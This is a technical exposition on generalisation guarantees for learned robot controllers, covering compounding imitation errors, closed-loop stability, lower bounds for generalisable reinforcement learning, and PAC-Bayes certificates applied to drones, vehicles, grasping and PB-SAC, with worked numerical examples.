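If the policy's command changes by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of displacement, one step can multiply the difference between two flights by at most 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. Over 100 steps, the difference could grow by a factor of up to 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The table shows how different factors change a difference of one millimetre.

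| Factor per step | 1 mm difference at the start, after 100 steps | New 1 mm error at every step, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13.8 m | 138 m |
| 1.0 | 1 mm | 10 cm |
| 0.9 | less than 0.0001 mm | 1 cm |

The effect on a generalisation bound depends on the method of proof. A covering argument groups nearby policies into balls and treats each ball as one policy, so it needs smaller balls if small differences between policies lead to very different flights. For the example network with 71,682 weights, making the balls 138,000 times smaller adds 71,682 × ln(138,000), or about 848,000, to the logarithm of the number of candidates. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 then takes about 42 million more environments. Other proofs multiply the capacity term by the sensitivity. Offsetting a factor of 13,800 then takes about 190 million times as much data, because the margin shrinks only with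 the square root of the sample size.

Wang and colleagues conclude that generalisation in such problems depends on the smoothness of the environment, the reward and the policy class, and they report simulations that support this. But a policy's Lipschitz constant limits only how strongly its commands respond to a change in state, not the direction of the response. Suppose a drone steers back towards its intended path, with a command of minus its displacement, and each step multiplies the difference between two trajectories by 0.9. If the command instead equals the displacement, the drone steers away from the path and each step multiplies the difference by 1.1. Both policies have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a bound that uses only this constant must allow for the faster growth in both cases.

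### Why imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Engineers often train a controller to copy an expert, such as a human pilot or a slow planning program. This is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit the expert's recorded commands. The recordings cover the states the expert visited, but the trained controller's own commands affect which states it reaches, and these may differ from the recorded ones.

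Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this difference leads to a bound that grows with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps in the task. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the copy chooses a different action from the expert in a state that the expert visits. The argument is as follows:

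- Until its first mistake, the copy reaches the same states as the expert would. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the copy's error rate at that step.
- After a mistake, the copy may be in a state unlike any in the recordings, and every remaining step may cost 1. The mistake can therefore add at most T to the total cost.
- Adding up all the steps gives an expected extra cost of at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T), which equals T²ε.

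An error rate of 0.1% could therefore add a cost of up to 2.5 in a task of 50 steps, and up to 250 in one of 500 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the quadratic bound cannot be improved in general, because in some problems the extra cost grows this fast.

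Their own result gives a tighter bound when mistakes are reversible. They measure ε in states that the copy visits, and define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. They then imagine the copy acting for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds a cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then at most u. Summing over all T steps gives an extra cost of at most uTε. If u is 5, the limit for 500 steps falls from 250 to 2.5. No expert can undo a crash, however, so in the worst case u is as large as T, which brings back the quadratic bound.

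Rapid mixing, meaning that the influence of a state fades quickly under the expert's control, keeps u small. If that influence is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, u is on the order of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to achieve a low error rate in the states the copy itself visits. The copy performs the task, the expert labels each state visited with the action it would have taken, and the copy retrains on all the data collected so far. Reinforcement learning in a simulator also gathers data from states the policy itself visits, so the T²ε bound does not apply to it directly.

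Hoeffding's inequality also remains valid when errors compound, if each data point is a complete flight, because a crash caused by fifty small errors still counts as a crash. However, an assessor cannot infer a low crash rate from a network's agreement with an expert on 99.9% of recorded commands.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The quadratic bound counts exact disagreements, which suits a choice such as left or right. But a steering command is a real number, and a learned policy will almost never reproduce it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n noiseless samples are enough to learn a function to within about 1/n, yet the expected rate of exact disagreement remains 1. With ε = 1, the bound is T², which is uninformative because the total cost can never exceed T. A useful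 bound must therefore measure how far apart the commands are, and the dynamics may increase that distance.

They prove that exponential growth is possible even under conditions that look favourable:

- The expert and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth.
- The effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.
- The learner has n recorded demonstrations, but does not know the dynamics and cannot consult the expert or try out a policy.
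- The learned policy is smooth and uses only the current state. Any randomness in its commands has the same distribution in every state.

For these conditions, they construct a family of problems in which supervised learning reaches an error of order ε_n on the expert's states, where ε_n shrinks as n grows. For every learning algorithm that produces such policies, at least one problem in the family leads to an execution error of at least

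constant × min( 1.05^H × ε_n, 1/(ML²) )

Here H is the horizon, L limits the slope of the learned policy, and M limits its curvature. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,300 for 200 steps. Since the proof makes no assumption about how the algorithm uses the recordings, the result also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings that include rewards.

Copying a stable expert on a stable machine can produce an unstable system. The proof centres on a pair of machines, each with two state coordinates. Each machine settles to zero both without control and under its own expert. The demonstrations that cover this part of the problem contain movement only in the second coordinate, where the two machines and their experts behave identically, so the learner cannot determine which machine it has.

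In one version, a learner that copies the expert's response to the second coordinate causes the first coordinate to grow or shrink at each step by these multipliers:

Machine 1: 1.5 + a

Machine 2: −0.875 + a

The number a is the learner's response to the first coordinate, which the demonstrations do not reveal. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes them 1.1875 and −1.1875, either of which multiplies an error by about 5,400 in 50 steps. Without control, the first machine is stable because its second coordinate counteracts the first. The copied command cancels this effect. Another part of the construction ensures that the learner makes a small initial error in the first coordinate.

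Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on such a system. With behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training while performance in rollouts got worse. Random commands did better than every learned policy because the system's own stability kept their effects from accumulating.

If the machine can be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^H, and no algorithm that uses only the expert's demonstrations can avoid it, whatever kind of policy it produces. This stronger result requires the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of the horizon.

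These worst-case results concern constructed problems and do not imply that every cloned controller diverges. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practical remedies. In action chunking, the policy issues several commands in a row without reading its sensors in between. This works for machines that are stable without control, because the effects of an error can die away before the policy reacts to them. The remedy for other machines is to add noise to the expert's commands during recording, so that the demonstrations show how the expert recovers. In tests on HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running robot, enough noise raised performance to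 about the level of more advanced methods that collect data in several rounds.

### Why a stable closed loop removes the growth

The closed loop is the machine together with the policy that controls it. Both 2025 papers use a strong form of stability that compares two runs of the same system. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of disturbances to the commands,

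distance after t steps ≤ C·ρ^t × (initial distance) + C × [ρ^(t−1)·e₁ + ρ^(t−2)·e₂ + … + e_t]

where e_k is the difference between the disturbances at step k. Older differences have smaller weights. If every e_k is at most e, the bracket is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times e, however long the run lasts. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the total effect of the disturbances never exceeds 10e. This is the same calculation as in the last row of the earlier table, where a new error of 1 mm at every step adds up to only 1 cm.

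Simchowitz and colleagues use this to bound the extra cost of a rollout when imitation is imperfect. If the closed loop with the *learned* policy is stable in this sense, and the policy has Lipschitz constant L, the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the policy's total command error on the expert's states. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the multiplier is 30 for any horizon. The total command error can still grow with the number of steps, but the loop does not amplify it exponentially.

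The result requires the machine to be stable under the learned policy, which stability under the expert does not guarantee, as the pair of machines shows. If engineers know the dynamics, they can restrict training to policies that stabilise the machine. In practice, they may also have a low-level controller that tracks position commands many times a second. Zhang and colleagues observe that such a controller can stabilise the system that responds to the network's commands. Proving stability for a loop that contains a neural network is a task for formal verification.

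Stability is also less useful for bounding collisions than tracking errors, because the result applies to costs that change gradually with the state, whereas the cost of a collision jumps from 0 to 1 when a drone passes a cylinder slightly too closely. Obstacles can also make the loop itself unstable. Two drones that start a millimetre apart, on either side of the line through a cylinder's centre, may pass it on opposite sides and end up metres apart even if both fly well.

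### Limited training hides information from the agent

The errors discussed so far arose because a policy reached unfamiliar states. A policy may also meet an unfamiliar environment, and the best response then differs from what ordinary training teaches. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, demonstrate this with a task in which an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right.

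In one experiment, DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to give the same answer every time it saw the same picture. This is the best policy for the training pictures, because the agent can learn all their labels. On a new picture, however, the agent repeats its first guess even when that guess is wrong.

Suppose, for example, that the training data support a probability of 80% that a new picture shows a shirt, 15% that it shows a coat and 5% that it shows a dress. Suppose also that the episode ends after 20 guesses. The expected number of wrong guesses depends on what the agent does:

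| Behaviour | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4.0 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | 1.3 |
| Try shirt, then coat, then dress | 0.25 |

All three kinds of agent could make no mistakes on the training pictures, where they are certain of the labels. On the new picture, the first makes 16 times as many mistakes as the last.

Ghosh and colleagues call the general situation an "epistemic POMDP". The training data are consistent with many possible worlds, which here are different ways of assigning labels to pictures. In this imaginary problem, one of these worlds is drawn at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that reflect the training data and some prior beliefs. The agent sees the current state but not which world it is in, so the problem is partially observable even though the picture fully determines the label. If the prior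 beliefs are correct, a policy's average return in the imaginary problem equals its expected return at test time.

The best policy for new environments generally needs memory, because earlier outcomes within the episode provide evidence about which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy may need to act at random. It may even take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. For example, a robot looking for the otters in an unfamiliar zoo may do best to look through the windows of each enclosure, although in every zoo it would be quicker to read the map correctly. Adding general-purpose randomness during training does not reliably produce such a policy, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

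This theory helps explain why a perfect training record may be misleading, but it does not bound a drone's crash rate. Such a bound would depend on the prior beliefs being correct. The reduction to whole environments allows policies with memory, so an engineer can train a policy that gathers information and then bound its risk in the usual way.

### Measured gaps between training and test performance

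Several groups, including the one that introduced CoinRun, had measured overfitting in deep reinforcement learning by 2018. Wang and colleagues describe the differences in test performance as huge. They classify the gap between training and test performance on CoinRun mostly as "external error", their term for the effect of a changed environment. But the training and test levels come from the same generator, so under the definitions used here the gap is an ordinary difference between performance on a sample and performance on its distribution.

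Ghosh and colleagues tested their theory on four Procgen games (Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball) in which earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance after training on 200 levels. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. LEEP achieved higher test returns than PPO, a standard training algorithm, on three games and matched it on BigFish. LEEP also had a smaller gap than PPO on all four games.

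They also trained on only 50 levels of Maze. PPO's return on the full range of levels fell as training continued and finished below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. For an assessor, the PPO result shows that training can make a controller worse across the full range of situations it may face.

In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues in 2025, the network got better at predicting the commands in held-out demonstrations, which came from the same distribution as the training data. Its performance deteriorated only when it had to act on its own predictions.

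### Lower bounds on learning to generalise

The simulation lemma, a classical result, shows that a policy generalises well between environments that differ very little. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two environments differ by at most r in the reward for any step and by at most p in their transition probabilities, then a policy's expected total reward over H steps differs between them by at most H(r + p). With 50 steps, identical transitions and r = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.05, so a policy trained in one environment will do almost as well in the other. With r = 0.02, the bound is 1, which gives no information because total rewards between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than that.

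Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that learning can become exponentially hard at about this point, where differences in reward are on the order of 1/H. Their environments share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions. One policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state, and an efficient algorithm can solve each one individually. The learner can also query a simulator at any state it likes. Nevertheless, for some such families, any algorithm needs on the order of

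min( A^H, 2^d )

queries to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average reward is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. Here A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries.

The proof arranges the possible histories as a tree with A^H paths. Small differences in reward are enough to hide the path that works in every environment. Solving any one environment yields a good path for that environment but no useful information about the shared one.

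Malik and colleagues also show that the problem becomes tractable if the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state, including states it would never reach. At each step, their algorithm samples environments, estimates the best reward still available after each action, and picks the action with the highest average estimate. For two actions, 50 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and 99% confidence, their formula requires about 2.5 million sampled environments per step. The proof covers only deterministic environments with the same transitions, which they acknowledge is very restrictive.

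Both results concern how hard it is to find a nearly optimal policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys positive results of the same type, which guarantee that a learned policy comes close to the best possible one after a certain number of episodes. Such a guarantee limits a drone's crash rate only if the best policy's crash rate is known. Checking an existing policy is much easier, because the margin in Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the number of steps, the sensitivity of the dynamics or the difficulty of training.

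## PAC-Bayes bounds and their results on controllers

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on how far training moved the policy from a starting point that the engineers fixed before they saw the data, whereas capacity bounds depend on everything the network could have learned. PAC-Bayes bounds can therefore be informative even for a network with far more weights than training environments, and several groups have calculated them for controllers.

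### The bound and its terms

The theory applies to a learner that produces a probability distribution over policies. Before sampling any environments, the engineers choose one distribution, P₀, called the prior. After seeing n environments, they choose another, P, called the posterior. The drone draws a policy at random from P before each flight, and R(P) and R̂(P) are the true and empirical risks averaged over these draws. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the engineers can choose P by any method, not just Bayes' rule, and the bound holds even if P₀ is a poor guess.

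Majumdar and colleagues use a version due to Andreas Maurer, which holds for eight or more environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution P satisfies

kl( R̂(P) ‖ R(P) ) ≤ [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

The terms have the following meanings:

- kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far apart two failure rates are. It is 0 when they are equal.
- KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is the average of ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) over policies π drawn from P.
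- ln(2√n/δ) is the price of confidence. For 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, it is 8.75.

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 50 policies and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them. The distance is then ln 50, or 3.9, the same logarithm that appears in the union bound. If the posterior instead spreads its probability equally over five good policies, the distance falls to ln 10, or 2.3.

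For a neural network, engineers usually give each weight its own normal distribution. If training shifts the centre of that distribution by s and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged, the weight adds s²/(2σ²) to the distance. The earlier example network has 71,682 weights. If its policies never crash in 1,000 environments and training shifts every weight by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the distance is 90 and the bound on the crash rate is 9.4%. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a distance of 358 and a bound of 31%. A shift of a full standard deviation gives a distance of 35,841, and the bound is useless. The VC bound for this network was vacuous below about 3.1 million environments, however little the weights moved.

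With a larger σ, the same shift adds less to the distance, but each flight uses noisier weights and the drone still has to avoid the cylinders. A low bound is therefore possible only for a network that tolerates random changes to its weights.

### Why the bound holds

The proof replaces an average over the posterior, which depends on the data, with an average over the prior, which does not. It has four steps:

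1. For any quantity f(π) that depends on the policy, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) + ln(the average of exp(f) under P₀). This is the change-of-measure inequality.
2. Let f(π) be n × kl(R̂(π)‖R(π)). For one fixed policy, the average of exp(f) over all possible samples is at most 2√n. Since the prior does not depend on the sample, the same limit applies to the average over policies drawn from P₀.
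3. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(f) under P₀ is at most 2√n/δ.
4. Putting this into the first step shows that the average of n × kl(R̂(π)‖R(π)) under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ). Because kl is convex, its value at the two average risks is no larger than its average value. Dividing by n gives the bound.

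The event in the third step involves only the prior, so the bound holds for all posteriors at once and the engineers can search freely among them. The second step fails if they use the same sample to choose the prior.

The proof also allows for randomness that the engineers do not control, such as gusts during a flight. Majumdar and colleagues treat the gusts as extra random parameters of the policy. If the gusts are independent of the policy's own parameters, their distribution is the same in the prior and the posterior, so they add nothing to the distance between the two.

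### From the inequality to a failure rate

The inequality limits the gap between the empirical risk and the true risk. This gives an upper bound on the true risk, which is the largest q for which kl(R̂(P)‖q) does not exceed the right-hand side. This value is called the kl inverse, and a computer can find it by trying larger and larger values of q.

Suppose the drone crashes in 5% of 1,000 environments, the distance is ln 50 and δ is 0.01. The right-hand side is (3.91 + 8.75)/1,000 = 0.0127, and the kl inverse is 9.2%. A simpler formula, which adds the square root of half the right-hand side to the empirical risk, gives 13.0%. Majumdar and colleagues minimise the simpler formula during training because it is easier to optimise, then report the kl inverse. Hoeffding's inequality gave 9.8% for the same crash record and a single policy fixed in advance. The kl form is tighter even after a search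 over 50 policies because it accounts for failure rates near 0 varying less between samples than those near one half.

The number of environments sets a floor below which the bound cannot go. In the best possible case, the policies never fail and the posterior equals the prior. The inequality then reduces to −ln(1 − q) ≤ ln(2√n/δ)/n. With δ = 0.01, it gives these values:

| Environments, all without failure | Lowest possible bound |
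|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.87% |
| 10,000 | 0.099% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012% |

No choice of prior, network or training method can improve these figures for this form of the bound. Limiting the failure rate to one in a million rollouts would require about 13.5 million environments without a failure. Most of the minimum limit would remain even without the factor 2√n. For one policy fixed in advance, 1,000 failure-free environments still give a limit of 0.46%.

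### Fifty steering rules in an obstacle field

Majumdar and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle that travels at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. Its sensor measures distances along 20 rays. Like the drone, the vehicle steers by a weighted sum of inverse distances, which turns it away from nearby obstacles. The team chose 50 sets of weights in advance and gave them equal prior probability. Each five-second rollout has a cost of 1 if the vehicle hits something.

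With a finite list of policies, finding the best posterior is a convex optimisation problem once the simulator has tried every policy in every training environment. To see how tight the bounds were, the team estimated the true risk from 100,000 further environments. All the bounds hold with 99% confidence:

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
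| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

These bounds are close enough to the true rates to be useful, mainly because the list of policies is short. The distance from a uniform prior over 50 policies is at most 3.9, so it loosens the bound less than the confidence term, which is 7.6 for 100 environments and 9.9 for 10,000. The true rate hardly improves with more data, because the best of these simple rules still crashes about one time in twelve.

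The 100,000 extra environments would themselves support a tighter guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of only 0.5 percentage points to a failure rate measured on that many fresh samples. If a simulator can generate new obstacle fields this easily, an assessor has little reason to compute the bound from the training environments. PAC-Bayes is more useful when environments are scarce.

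In a second experiment, the vehicle's policy had ten adjustable weights and the posterior was a normal distribution. The collision cost is either 0 or 1, so gradient-based training could not use it directly. Majumdar and colleagues trained on a smooth substitute based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, then computed the bound for the real cost. With 100 environments, the bound on the collision rate was 22.4%, while the estimated true rate was about 7.5%. This policy distribution crashed less often than the one chosen from the list of 50, but its bound was weaker than the 17.8% obtained there with the same number of environments, so an assessor who ranked the two controllers by their bounds would have picked the worse one.

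The team chose from 100 steering rules for the physical drone using 1,000 simulated environments, and obtained the guarantee of 88.6% success. The drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. It carried no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a 40-ray distance sensor would have measured. The flights suggest that the simulator was not badly wrong, but 20 flights are too few to confirm the guarantee. At 99% confidence, two failures in 20 are compatible with a failure rate as high as 36%, about three times the 11.4% that the guarantee allows.

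### A neural network that chooses grasps

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks in 2017, using classifiers of handwritten digits. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, then used gradient descent to adjust the centre and width of the posterior to minimise the bound itself. Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, calls these bounds the most notable showcase of PAC-Bayes methods.

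Majumdar and colleagues used a similar procedure for a simulated robot arm that picks up objects from a table. The policy takes a depth image and outputs a position and a wrist angle for the gripper. VGG16, a large network already trained on photographs, first turns the image into 25,088 numbers, which feed three added layers. VGG16's weights stay fixed, so they add nothing to the distance between prior and posterior. The posterior covers only the weights of the three added layers, but there are still many of them, because each unit in the first added layer has 25,088 weights and a bias.

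The prior reflects some knowledge of the task. The network outputs a correction to the object's estimated centre of mass, and making no correction is already a reasonable guess. The prior therefore centres every weight very close to 0, with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1).

With 2,000 training objects and 99% confidence, the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 70.6% on new objects from the same source. The arm succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. An identical network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty succeeded on about 78.0%. This suggests that the penalty also reduced overfitting, although it is only one comparison.

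Part of the gap between 70.6% and 82.0% comes from how the team estimated the empirical risk. This risk is an average over all networks in the posterior and cannot be calculated exactly, so they drew 1,000 networks and used a second kl inverse to allow for the sampling error. If the failure rate on the training objects was 18%, the same as on the new ones, the allowance for drawing only 1,000 networks raises it to 23%, and the main bound then raises it to 29.4%. With 30,000 draws, as in the ten-weight experiment, the guarantee would have been about 75%. Majumdar and colleagues also expected more draws to help.

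Under the same assumption, the distance between prior and posterior is only about 11, which a shift of 4.7 standard deviations in a single weight would produce. Training can therefore have changed the distribution very little. Much of the arm's skill must come from the fixed VGG16 network and the centre-of-mass rule, and the bound is informative because they left little to learn.

The task is also easier than that of most controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The network makes one decision per object, and the arm then carries out a fixed movement without using the camera again, so the network's errors cannot accumulate over a sequence of commands. The team tried 750 grasps on each object and trained the network to predict the most robust successful one, which is closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning.

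### Priors informed by data

A prior based on general knowledge is often far from any policy that works well. The engineers can get a better prior by splitting the sample. They train on one part, centre the prior on the result, and compute the bound from the other part. The theorem still applies because the second part did not influence the prior. The posterior may depend on both parts.

The cost is that fewer environments count in the bound. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer has 1,000 environments and ends up with a posterior that fails in 5% of those used for the bound:

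| | Prior fixed without data | Prior trained on half the data |
|---|---|---|
| Environments in the bound | 1,000 | 500 |
| Distance from prior to posterior | 100 | 5 |
| Bound on the failure rate (δ = 0.01) | 21.5% | 11.7% |

Giving up half the sample is worthwhile here because the distance shrinks twentyfold. If the engineer keeps the prior as the posterior, the distance is 0 and the procedure becomes an ordinary test on held-out data.

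Majumdar and colleagues named the choice of prior as a promising way to improve their bounds, and suggested using a physics model or demonstrations by a human expert. Members of the group later tried several sources of information, and the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) lists three of these studies among the applications of PAC-Bayes in robot learning. Veer and Majumdar (2021) trained vision-based planners to choose among short pre-computed movements, and obtained the prior with an evolutionary search. Ren and colleagues (2021) worked on imitation learning. They trained a generative model on expert demonstrations to get a distribution over behaviours, then adjusted this distribution in new environments by minimising the bound. Agarwal and colleagues (2022) used a generative model to produce artificial environments for training the prior, and saved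 the real environments for the bound. Unrealistic artificial environments do not invalidate the guarantee, because an inaccurate model only worsens the prior.

### One policy instead of a distribution

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average risk of policies drawn from the posterior. A limit of 12.1% allows a posterior in which 12.1% of the policies always crash and the rest never do. This is acceptable if the drone draws a new policy before every flight. But a manufacturer would normally install one policy permanently, so a buyer could receive a drone that crashes every time.

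Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use a less common form of the bound that covers a single policy π drawn once from P. For costs between 0 and C, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + (1/λ) × [ ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) + ln(1/δ) ] + λC²/(8n)

The engineers must fix λ, a positive number, before they see the data. The logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior, evaluated at the policy actually drawn, replaces the distance between the two distributions. If the posterior puts all its probability on one of 50 policies that are equally likely under the prior, the ratio is 50. With 1,000 environments, δ = 0.01 and the best value of λ, the margin is 6.5 percentage points, the same as the union bound gives.

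Boroujeni and colleagues combine PAC-Bayes bounds with the stability guarantees discussed in the previous section. Their controller uses a known model of the machine to infer the latest disturbance, then passes the record of disturbances through a neural network that is stable for every setting of its weights. If the machine is already stable, or another controller has stabilised it, the closed loop is stable for any choice of weights, so every policy in the prior and the posterior is stable and the bound only has to cover performance. The result requires the model to be exact and the disturbances to have finite total energy, which rules out random noise that continues at the same strength indefinitely.

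Their bound also requires the cost to have an upper limit. Many costs in control engineering have none, including the commonly used squared distance from a target. Boroujeni and colleagues compress such a cost L with the formula C × tanh(L/γ), where C is the upper limit and γ is a typical cost. A run that costs γ counts as 0.76C, one that costs 2γ as 0.96C, and anything much worse as almost C. The guarantee covers the compressed cost, which barely distinguishes a poor run from a disastrous one. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) raises this objection to capped costs in general, and adds that the cap has to reflect the worst controller under consideration, even if nobody would deploy it. A cost that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise avoids the problem.

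Herceg removes the cap for machines with linear dynamics, a squared cost and Gaussian disturbances. He also transfers the guarantee to a single deterministic controller, the average of the posterior. In his formulation the cost is a convex function of the adjustable parameters, so the average controller's cost is no higher than the average cost of the controllers in the posterior. His computable bound contains a further term for the mismatch between the sampled and true disturbances. The averaging argument does not extend to neural networks, since averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) also covers only linear systems, but does not require the engineers to know the dynamics. It gives a bound for a finite list of controllers, using recorded trajectories from each one.

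### PB-SAC: a certificate computed during training

The controllers discussed so far learned from whole environments and used fairly simple training methods. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, a paper at the ICML conference, apply PAC-Bayes to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. SAC trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and other networks, the critics, to predict the rewards that will follow. The new algorithm, PB-SAC, treats the actor's weights as the centre of a normal distribution over policies, and works as follows:

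1. The actor and critics learn as in ordinary SAC. To explore, the algorithm often draws several policies from the distribution and takes the action that the critics rate highest.
2. Every 20,000 steps, the current policy collects 100 new rollouts of 500 steps each.
3. PB-SAC uses some of these rollouts to adjust the distribution so as to improve the bound, and the others to calculate a certificate.
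4. The actor then stays fixed for a while as the critics adapt to the changed distribution, using 256 policies drawn from it. Without this step, performance dropped after every adjustment.

The certificate is a lower limit on the discounted return, the total reward with each later step counting slightly less. Let V(P) be the expected return of policies drawn from P, and V̂(P) its estimate from n rollouts of H steps. If rewards lie between 0 and R per step, and the discount factor is γ, then the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

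V(P) ≥ V̂(P) − √( τ × R²(1 − γ^(2H)) / (n(1 − γ²)) × [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ) ] )

The proof combines the same change of measure as before with an inequality by Daniel Paulin for data from a Markov chain, in which the next state depends on the past only through the current one. The factor τ corrects for this dependence. It is the smallest value of t × ((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))² over all tolerances ε, where t is the number of steps after which the starting state changes the probabilities of later states by at most ε. τ is therefore considerably larger than the ordinary mixing time. For the warehouse-patrol drone, whose mixing time was seven steps at the usual tolerance, τ is about 59.

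Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning, by Fard and Pineau in 2010 and with Szepesvári in 2011, were much looser. According to Zitouni and colleagues, the 2011 bound relied on the Bellman error, the mismatch between the predicted value of a state and the reward plus the predicted value of the next state. Converting this error into an error in the return makes the data required grow as 1/(1 − γ)⁴. For γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 100 million, whereas the new bound grows as 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 100. The older work also had a different purpose, as it dealt with an agent that learns within one environment. Majumdar and colleagues note that the 2010 bounds assumed finitely many states and actions and a policy that sees the full state.

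Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), where it performed about as well as ordinary SAC. They present the certificates as curves rather than a table of values, and describe them as non-vacuous and tighter as training progresses. On HalfCheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and widened at times when performance fluctuated.

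The formula shows what makes the certificates tight or loose. With their settings (γ = 0.99, H = 500, δ = 0.1), a maximum reward of 1 per step and all 100 rollouts in the bound, the highest possible return is about 99. The amount to subtract from the estimated return is then:

| Dependence factor τ | Distance 0 | Distance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 59 | 8.9 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 227 |

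The return cannot exceed 99, so a deduction of 227 leaves no guaranteed return. The certificates are useful only if τ is moderate or the posterior stays very close to the prior. Since PB-SAC calculates the certificate from only some of the 100 rollouts, the real deductions are larger than these.

### Checking PB-SAC against its theorem

The theorem holds only if the value used for τ is at least the true one. PB-SAC estimates τ from how quickly the rewards in a rollout stop resembling earlier rewards, cross-checks this against features of the state, and keeps the largest estimate so far. Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge that an underestimate makes the certificate overconfident. This can happen because rewards may stop depending on the past sooner than states do. For example, a drone might earn the same rewards in both halves of a warehouse and rarely cross between them, so its rewards would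 not reveal how slowly its position mixes. δ does not include the chance of such an error. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, the team fixed τ at values from 1 to 1,000 and found the certificates still meaningful at the high end. They equate a value of 1 with independent data, but by their own definition τ is at least 4.

Because the 100 rollouts are independent of one another, each can count as one data point, as in *PAC-Bayes Control*, and the bound then does not depend on τ. When the distance term dominates, the two approaches give the same margin at a τ of about 98. Above that value, counting whole rollouts gives a tighter bound. It also needs no assumption about mixing.

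PB-SAC repeatedly shifts the prior towards the current posterior, which keeps the distance between them small. This need not violate the theorem, which only requires that the prior be independent of the rollouts used in the certificate. PB-SAC collects new rollouts for each certificate, so it can use a data-informed prior that depends on earlier rollouts, provided the algorithm does not move the prior between collecting the new rollouts and calculating the certificate. The published pseudocode meets this condition.

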